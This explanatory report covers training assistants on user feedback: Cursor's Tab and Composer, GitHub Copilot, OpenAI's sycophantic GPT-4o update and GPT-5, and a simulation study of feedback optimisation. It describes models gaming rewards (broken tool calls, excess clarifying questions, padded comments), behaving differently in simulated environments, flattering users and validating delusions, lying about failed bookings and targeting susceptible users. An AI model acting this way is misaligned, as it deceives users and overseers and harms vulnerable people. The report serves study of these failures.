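The team kept two predictions, whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would send another message within ten minutes, but used them only to help choose good responses for supervised fine-tuning. The main score in reinforcement learning came from trained annotators, who ranked responses by how engaging they were. Meta then used live tests of engagement to judge whether each new version was an improvement.

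## Cursor: training a coding assistant on what developers accept and keep

A heart reaction shows that a user liked a message. But programmers usually have to use the code they ask for, so they accept, reject, correct or delete it. These actions partly show whether the code was useful, because someone who needs a working program has little reason to keep code that breaks it.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, has trained two models on what developers accept and keep: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November the product had become Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

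### When to show a suggestion

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts what they will do next. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignore it. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

Tab has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code so far sometimes doesn't show what the programmer wants. GitHub's rival assistant, Copilot, used a separate small model to hide suggestions that scored below 15%, according to a 2022 outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions.

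To explain the method, they use a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. On average, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15, so showing it is better than showing nothing, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Cursor's real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

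The designers choose the threshold by setting the rewards. Rewards of 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one would lower it to 10%. At a threshold of 25%, one useful suggestion counts as much as three interruptions, and the designers cannot tell from a record of what programmers accepted whether the programmers would agree with that weighting.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790, and they would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

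Making fewer suggestions could explain nearly all of this increase. If programmers would have rejected all 210 of the missing suggestions, leaving them out would alone have raised the acceptance rate by 27%. Tab is unlikely to have left out only suggestions that programmers would have rejected, so it probably also made better suggestions, or shorter ones that were easier to accept.

Few outsiders can test the method properly, because it needs heavy user traffic. The developers of RLinf, an open-source training system, rebuilt it for *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025). They lacked enough real users, so they had a language model score the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. This shows that the training can raise the scores a language model gives, but it doesn't show that programmers would accept more suggestions.

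### Why GitHub stopped relying on acceptance

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Developers told GitHub that this did not reflect what they needed, so it also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accept and keep.

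Acceptance rate and the number of accepted and retained characters can rank suggestions in opposite orders. Suppose Copilot offers a closing bracket and a 200-character function 100 times each. Programmers accept and keep 60 of the brackets, and they accept 30 of the functions and keep 20. The bracket has twice the acceptance rate, but it adds only 60 characters to the finished code, while the function adds 4,000. GitHub reports that its new model raised accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

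Counting retained characters could reward padding. An early version of GitHub's model wrote overlong suggestions with too many comments, the notes in code that a computer ignores. GitHub, which calls this reward hacking, added penalties for unnecessary comments. The company lists quality, relevance and helpfulness as the aims of that training, so the character count may not have caused the problem. But comments don't stop a program from working, and a programmer may not bother to delete them, so training on retained characters could easily produce the same problem.

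Before an A/B test, GitHub's own developers and partners compare models in their daily work and comment on readability, trust and "taste". Experts in particular programming languages also review the suggestions. *Mellum* (2025) describes how JetBrains, which makes programming software, tracks both the acceptance rate and the share of all code that users write through completion. A model that raised its acceptance rate by hardly ever suggesting anything would score badly on the second measure.

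### A new version every five hours

Like other coding agents, Composer first learns in simulated environments. These can imitate a programmer's computer well, but the programmer is much harder to imitate. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a further stage of training on real use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer.
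2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs offline evaluations, including its own test, CursorBench, to check that the new version has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

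Speed matters because the calculation behind the update assumes that the data came from the current model. The method estimates how to change the model so as to raise its average reward, *J*:

$$\nabla J = \text{average of } \left[ R \times \nabla \ln P(\text{action, given the code}) \right]$$

Here *R* is the reward for an action, *P* is the model's probability of taking it, and ∇ gives the change to the model that most increases what follows. The average has to include each action as often as the current model takes it. Suppose a model offers edit A 80% of the time and edit B 20% of the time, and an update reverses those proportions. Data from before the update would give A four times its proper weight and B a quarter of its proper weight. Jackson and colleagues also say that training on older data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

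Live training cannot replace the simulations. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people would not use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. A simulation can also run the same task 16 or 128 times, which helps separate skill from luck. A real request gets one attempt, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a lot of data.

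Cassano would not reveal the reward used for Composer 2, and said only that the live training uses signs that a user was "happy or sad". In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in A/B tests. The first, the "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. The second uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of success, such as moving on to another feature, or of failure, such as pasting in an error report.

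Cursor tested the live training on Composer 1.5. Edits were 2.28% more likely to persist, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delay fell by 10.3%. The shorter wait may explain some of the fall in dissatisfaction. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the margins of error. If 80% of edits persisted before and the increase is relative, about 81.8% did afterwards. AI Engineer (2026) reports that giving Cursor's agent a better search tool had produced a similar gain of 2.6% in large projects.

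### How Composer avoided bad rewards

To read a file or run a command, Composer must write a tool call in the correct format. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to produce a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. With the rewards from the Tab example, an attempt with a 10% chance of success would lose 0.15 on average, while a broken call would lose nothing. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as examples of bad behaviour.

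Tab also isn't penalized for showing no suggestion, but its designers intended this, since a programmer can carry on typing. A broken tool call, by contrast, doesn't help someone who has asked an agent to do a job.

Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they noticed the broken calls, but Heule and Katz describe alerts at Cursor that go off when a model makes far more tool errors than usual.

The other hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the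 share, but they have not published the new formula. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had found the opposite bias in users' reactions, which favoured long answers over clarifying questions. In both cases, designers had to decide how often the assistant should ask.

The same problem affects the interpretation of the A/B test. Suppose 80 of every 100 edits persist. If the agent withholds four risky edits, one of which would have persisted, 79 of the remaining 96 persist. The rate rises from 80% to 82.3%, a bigger relative gain than Cursor reported, but users end up with one fewer lasting edit. Cursor's corrected reward may well have prevented this, but the number of lasting edits per request would be a better test than the percentage alone.

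### Do real users make hacks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores users' responses. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a hack just earns a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each hack is in effect reported as a bug.

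Cassano offers some support for this. Composer sometimes detected that it was in a simulated environment and tried tricks there that it did not use in production. Training on real work removes that problem.

The two hacks are weaker support. Users may have been annoyed by broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect training. Users who got a question instead of an edit also did not stop the assistant from doing this more often. In both cases, Cursor's staff had to correct the reward. Meta's assistant also learned to say goodbye at the wrong times from real users' heart reactions.

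Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the reward didn't capture what users wanted in either of these cases. Real users help mainly by producing other evidence, such as complaints or a falling rate of edits, that staff can compare with the reward. In the meantime, a failed attempt in Cursor wastes a customer's time, not just computing time as it would in a simulation.

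### Faults that appear after the feedback

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects this to change as agents work alone for longer and users judge a finished result instead of each edit. That feedback would show more clearly whether the result was good, but it would be harder to work out why. In its account of the later Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which decisions deserved the reward.

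Many faults take far longer than an hour to surface. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used automated checkers to examine about 300,000 changes that five AI assistants had made to public software projects. Devin, one of the assistants, used a variable it had never defined, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Of the flaws the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Cursor introduced at least one flaw in 10.9% of its changes. Across all five assistants, however, 89% of flaws made code harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail.

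AI-written code is not necessarily worse than people's. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that developers reversed 11.4% of Cursor's accepted contributions within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of those by humans. These contributions were made before Cursor described its live training of Composer. However, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), which covered 807 projects that adopted Cursor, found a temporary gain in speed but a lasting rise in the code's complexity and in warnings from automated checkers.

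Cursor could wait longer before counting an edit as a success, but updates would then be much slower. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed code from several agents for at least five months. Among the lines that someone later changed, the median time to the first change was about 40 days, long enough for Cursor to release about 190 versions of Composer. A later change also doesn't necessarily mean the code was faulty, since working code can be removed when a project's needs change. Only 36% of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that altered agents' code fixed bugs, while 38% improved it or added features.

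Code can also persist despite its faults. Xia and Miller tracked code in 182 projects for *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). By the end of the study, 75.8% of the lines written by agents were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the lines written by people. The difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for project, file type and the age of each line. But within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A company that judged code only by persistence would have rated the agents' code at least as highly as people's, even though it needed more repairs.

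Acceptance is also less informative when nobody reads the code. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, using Cursor's data, that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to about 40% in a month in 2026. An edit may stay in those users' code only because no one has looked at it yet.

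## ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5: conflicts between user metrics and designers

Programmers can test the code Cursor suggests by running it, but people who ask ChatGPT about a business idea or a quarrel usually can't test the answer, and may like it mainly because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT‑4o that users had preferred in testing, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, which it had trained to flatter less, and many users demanded the old model back.

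### The April 2025 update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI compared versions of GPT‑4o, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

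HH then had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's leaders had to weigh this objection against the A/B test results. They decided to launch HH. OpenAI later explained that they did so because the users who had tried it responded well. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day.

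Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a roughly 24-hour switch back to GG, the version from late March.

GG was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the flattery.

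### How small changes combined

OpenAI usually tests many adjustments separately, then combines them in one update. The April update included changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, remembered past conversations and drew on fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

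A hypothetical example shows how testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.10 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward narrows the gap by 0.06, and two other changes narrow it by 0.03 each. With any one of these changes, the frank answer still leads by at least 0.04. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training makes it more likely.

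OpenAI staff mentioned other causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who wrote that HH launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

OpenAI describes the thumbs reward as new in April, so it cannot explain why GG was already too flattering in March. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests an older cause. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT was asking users to choose between two answers. People who worked on the training said GPT‑4o learned from a distillation of these choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization" (LUPO).

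Early versions of GPT‑4o that relied heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Chatbot Arena did far better than expected, and the released model brought in many more daily users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

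The success on Chatbot Arena was weaker confirmation than it looked, because visitors there also choose between two answers. A model trained to win such comparisons should do well there whether its answers are better or just more charming. The science and reasoning tests were more independent, but they would not have detected other real improvements, such as clearer explanations of everyday matters.

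### Were the designers right and the users wrong?

Willison (2025) took the common view that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B tests over its vibe checks. OpenAI accepts that launching HH was the wrong decision, but it is less clear that designers in general had noticed a problem that users had missed.

The two accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection, and three employees told them that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but the people deciding on the launch heard only that something felt wrong.

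The failure was partly due to the designers' own choice of tests. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, which could have settled the question before the launch. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already told the assistant not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out at the time. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

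One correct objection is also weak evidence of how often such objections are correct. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. Then 8 of their 26 objections, or 31%, would be right, and giving testers a veto would block more sound updates than faulty ones. But a 31% chance of a serious fault would easily justify a week's delay to find out why they were uneasy, and OpenAI had no urgent reason to release HH that Friday.

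Users' choices and return visits in the A/B test suggested that they liked HH, and presumably they did. OpenAI treated this as evidence that HH was a better assistant, but later said the test had lacked signals that would have shown sycophancy in enough detail.

Other users then exposed the fault within about two days by publicly posting ChatGPT's answers, which showed that it was praising bad ideas. A person in an A/B test sees only their own conversation, and a compliment is more convincing to someone who does not know that everybody else is getting it too. The critics were ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the majority may well have gone on liking HH. The complaints mattered because they contained examples that OpenAI could compare with its own rules, which it could not do with a percentage of thumbs-ups.

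### Harm that satisfied users did not report

Users complained about flattery they found ridiculous, but the more serious problem was flattery that users believed and so had no reason to complain about. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

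Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told one man, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of these people might have become ill anyway, and OpenAI considers the question open. But some of them used ChatGPT for many hours every day, so a metric based on daily returns would have counted them as successes.

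*Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Posts about seeking psychological support from ChatGPT or becoming attached to it began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o was released in May 2024. The researchers believe their monitoring system could have detected the trend months before it became a public issue, though this is easier to say in hindsight, when we know which of the forum's many trends mattered.

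### Training GPT‑5 to flatter less

OpenAI trained GPT‑5 to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT‑4o to 0.052 for GPT‑5's fast version and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering.

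OpenAI also looked for sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done properly in April. In a random sample of responses from the fast version, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT‑4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. It is encouraging that the two kinds of test agree, but if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, GPT‑5 could have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds.

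Outside experts also found GPT‑5 safer. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT‑4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT‑5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition rather than just recommending a crisis line. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found a significant improvement, except in how GPT‑5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

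These verdicts may make the model that OpenAI launched in August look better than it was, because the company had updated it on 3 October with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on new sets of difficult conversations, using the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow.

| Test | GPT‑5, 15 August | GPT‑5, 3 October |
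|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August scores make GPT‑5's behaviour look worse than it was in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly. But they show that training the model not to flatter had not taught it to respond well to someone losing touch with reality. OpenAI launched GPT‑5 without a test for this, as it had launched HH without a test for sycophancy.

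### Why users wanted GPT‑4o back

When OpenAI released GPT‑5, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman announced that paying subscribers could keep using GPT‑4o and that OpenAI would watch how many did so before deciding how long to offer it.

Users may have had reasons to object to losing GPT‑4o besides missing its flattery. Newgas, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thought OpenAI might conclude that users wanted flattery, but blamed much of the trouble on a botched launch that left users with lower limits and worse models. Altman's posts, collected by Willison (2025), support the point about limits, since OpenAI promised to double them for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Some subscribers also told OpenAI that they needed time to move creative work to the new model.

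The Reddit study found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT‑5, and contrasts this with OpenAI's estimate that it makes up 1.9% of ChatGPT use. Both figures could be right. If 1.9% of users had an emotional bond with ChatGPT and each was about 23 times as likely to complain as anyone else, they would produce 30.5% of the complaints. The complaints therefore show how much the change hurt some people, but not how many people it hurt.

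OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a sample of conversations after GPT‑5's release showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that people without delusions can also form powerful bonds with these models, and argues that companies should give users at least several months to move from one model to another. OpenAI could have reduced the flattery without withdrawing GPT‑4o overnight. It would then have learned more from the complaints, because users would have been objecting only to the new model and not also to the loss of the old one.

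The launch also showed that designers would have underestimated demand for reasoning models if they had judged it by how often users selected them. Before GPT‑5, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and fewer than 1% of free users did so on a given day. GPT‑5 came with a router, software that automatically sends harder questions to the reasoning version. Daily use of reasoning models soon rose to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Yet the router itself learns partly from users, including from when they switch models and which responses they prefer.

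### Growth targets and a choice of personalities

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

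Part of OpenAI's response was to let users choose the assistant's personality. It had promised this after the April rollback, and GPT‑5.1 launched in November with eight personalities, as *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities* reports. Users could later also adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. This suits the many people who just want a friendlier or terser assistant, but it does not protect people whose judgement is already impaired. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret is unlikely to switch to a more sceptical personality. Designers still have to decide how far the friendliest setting may go in agreeing with users, and what the default should be.

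Competition soon made user signals a top priority at OpenAI again. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LMArena, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. His memo called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena. The Wall Street Journal linked this to the preference training behind GPT‑4o, and reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that training's effects. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

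There is a reasonable case for Altman's instruction, because OpenAI could now measure sycophancy, which it could not do in April, and could give that measurement its own weight in training. But a high LMArena ranking does not show whether the safeguards are working, since GPT‑4o had also reached the top of that leaderboard. Only the separate tests can show that, and they cover only the failures OpenAI has thought to measure.

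Despite the renewed attention to users' wishes, ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The retirement of GPT‑4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said complaints from GPT‑4o's users had directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, which had better personalities, more help with creative work and more settings. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day.

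Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this 0.1% is about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times larger. The percentage also understates how popular GPT‑4o was among people who had access to it, because only paying subscribers did, and they had to select it. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying subscribers.

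Even 2% is a small minority, and a company cannot maintain every old model for ever. But the protests were about how badly people would be affected, which the figure does not measure. Some users built their own versions through the API, where GPT‑4o remained available. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated people could benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot, and that those most attached to GPT‑4o might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

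OpenAI gave 15 days' notice this time, after giving none in August. It let business customers keep using GPT‑4o in their customized assistants until 3 April. By May it was giving 30 days' notice for GPT‑4.5 and 90 for o3, which is closer to what Platformer had recommended.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it launches models. Some of these promises are easy to check against OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which list changes to ChatGPT.

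| Promise in spring 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | Reported such a test for GPT‑5 in August 2025 |
| Offer several default personalities | Offered eight with GPT‑5.1 in November 2025 |
| Seek "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | Revised the Model Spec in September 2025, partly in response to public input |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model first in an "alpha" phase | Mentioned no such phase in the release notes from May 2025 to May 2026 |
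| Announce even subtle changes and explain known limitations | Announced many small changes, usually without limitations |

The last promise followed from OpenAI's admission that it had not proactively announced HH, because it expected the update to be subtle. The release notes have since described even small changes in tone, such as a January 2026 update that made GPT‑5.2 more conversational. The June 2025 notes on a new voice mode listed its known faults, but the 2026 notes on changes in tone and style mention only improvements.

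On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT‑5.2 spends reasoning at its standard and light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the "extended" setting by mistake, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until OpenAI corrected the mistake on 4 February. The release notes cover both changes in an entry from that day.

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only contrary evidence is testers' impressions. By the release of GPT‑5.1, OpenAI had added emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania to its standard pre-launch safety tests. It also began counting unwanted responses to people in distress, both during A/B tests and after launch.

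Small A/B tests are poor at detecting such rare failures, and OpenAI acknowledges that its measurements have wide error bars. If 5 in 10,000 responses are unwanted and each version produces 20,000 responses, the old version would give about 10 unwanted responses and a new one that was 50% worse would give about 15. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 5, so the test could not reliably tell the versions apart. OpenAI's offline tests avoid this problem by using very long conversations in which earlier models had already behaved badly, but they do not measure how common a failure is. Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI introduced in June 2026, can help estimate that frequency unless the failure is extremely rare.

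OpenAI launched GPT‑5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than the October version of GPT‑5 on the offline tests for both mental health and emotional reliance. The decision was defensible, because the model still did much better than the August version and early A/B results suggested a slight improvement on mental health. But it shows that a decline on these tests does not automatically stop a launch, so someone has to decide how much decline to accept.

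The other available cases are no closer to a repeat of HH. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini in less than a week, after automated monitoring detected more responses flagged for their content, but users had already received the update. In December, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT‑5.2 to improve it, though the Journal does not report that the employees objected to how the model treated users. A fair test of the promise would be a model that users prefer in an A/B test but that worries the Model Behavior team. Outsiders would probably hear of such a case only if OpenAI launched the model and later regretted it.

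The promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is even harder to assess. OpenAI's October 2025 goal for daily users is not evidence that it kept this promise, because people may return to ChatGPT without benefiting from it.

### User signals in 2026

OpenAI still uses feedback to adjust ChatGPT's conversational style. It said that GPT‑5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, responded directly to user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that such problems do not always show up in benchmarks. The new version had fewer needless caveats and dead ends. Two weeks later, OpenAI reduced the model's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI does not say why the model used them. A teaser gives the user a reason to send another message, so a metric that rewards longer conversations would tend to encourage teasers. HH had likewise done too much to keep people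 talking.

Real conversations are also used in safety tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests from actual use and refused fewer harmless ones.

The Model Spec now addresses the conflict between pleasing users and overruling them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest revision that warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, ChatGPT may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI also removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as guidance on style. OpenAI had reason to know from the reception of GPT‑5 that users consider warmth more than a minor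 matter of style.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing, though it had helped to judge GPT‑5 safer than GPT‑4o a year earlier. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group found failures in five key areas. The two verdicts are compatible, because GPT‑5 can be safer than GPT‑4o without ChatGPT for Teens being safe enough for teenagers.

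## Simulated training on user approval: harm to a small group of users

The April 2025 version of ChatGPT flattered so many people that critics noticed within two days. An assistant that behaved badly only with users likely to welcome it would be much harder to catch. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that training on user approval can produce such an assistant.

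### How the simulation worked

Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's ratings would have been expensive, and in these situations possibly unethical, so language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations in four settings:

- **Therapy:** the user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or taking drugs, and hopes for encouragement.
- **Booking:** the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see that it has failed.
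- **Advice:** the user is undecided about something risky, such as skipping medication.
- **Politics:** the user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

The assistant was Llama 3 8B, which was already safety-trained. Another model, usually a second copy of Llama, rated each of its answers from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the assistant with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, and repeated the process with the new version.

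At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an essential drug wouldn't make much difference. Gemma 2, a family of Google models with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

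The booking result is the most convincing because it does not depend on gullible users. Any user who cannot see the error message will be pleased to be told that the table is booked. Kongsilp's simulated customers likewise thanked agents that had failed to update a database.

### Targeting 2% of users

Not every user in the therapy setting would realistically want encouragement to relapse, so the researchers divided the users into a susceptible group, who rewarded harmful validation, and the rest, who did not. Before each conversation, the assistant saw notes describing the user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot if they were susceptible, and as independent if they were not.

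Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. In one demonstration, two nearly identical users called Mateo had each shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The assistant offered to help the "independent" Mateo explore the causes of his anger. It told the "gullible" one that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

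The assistant learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one test, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was whether a user liked red or blue. In another, both groups opened with the same message, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

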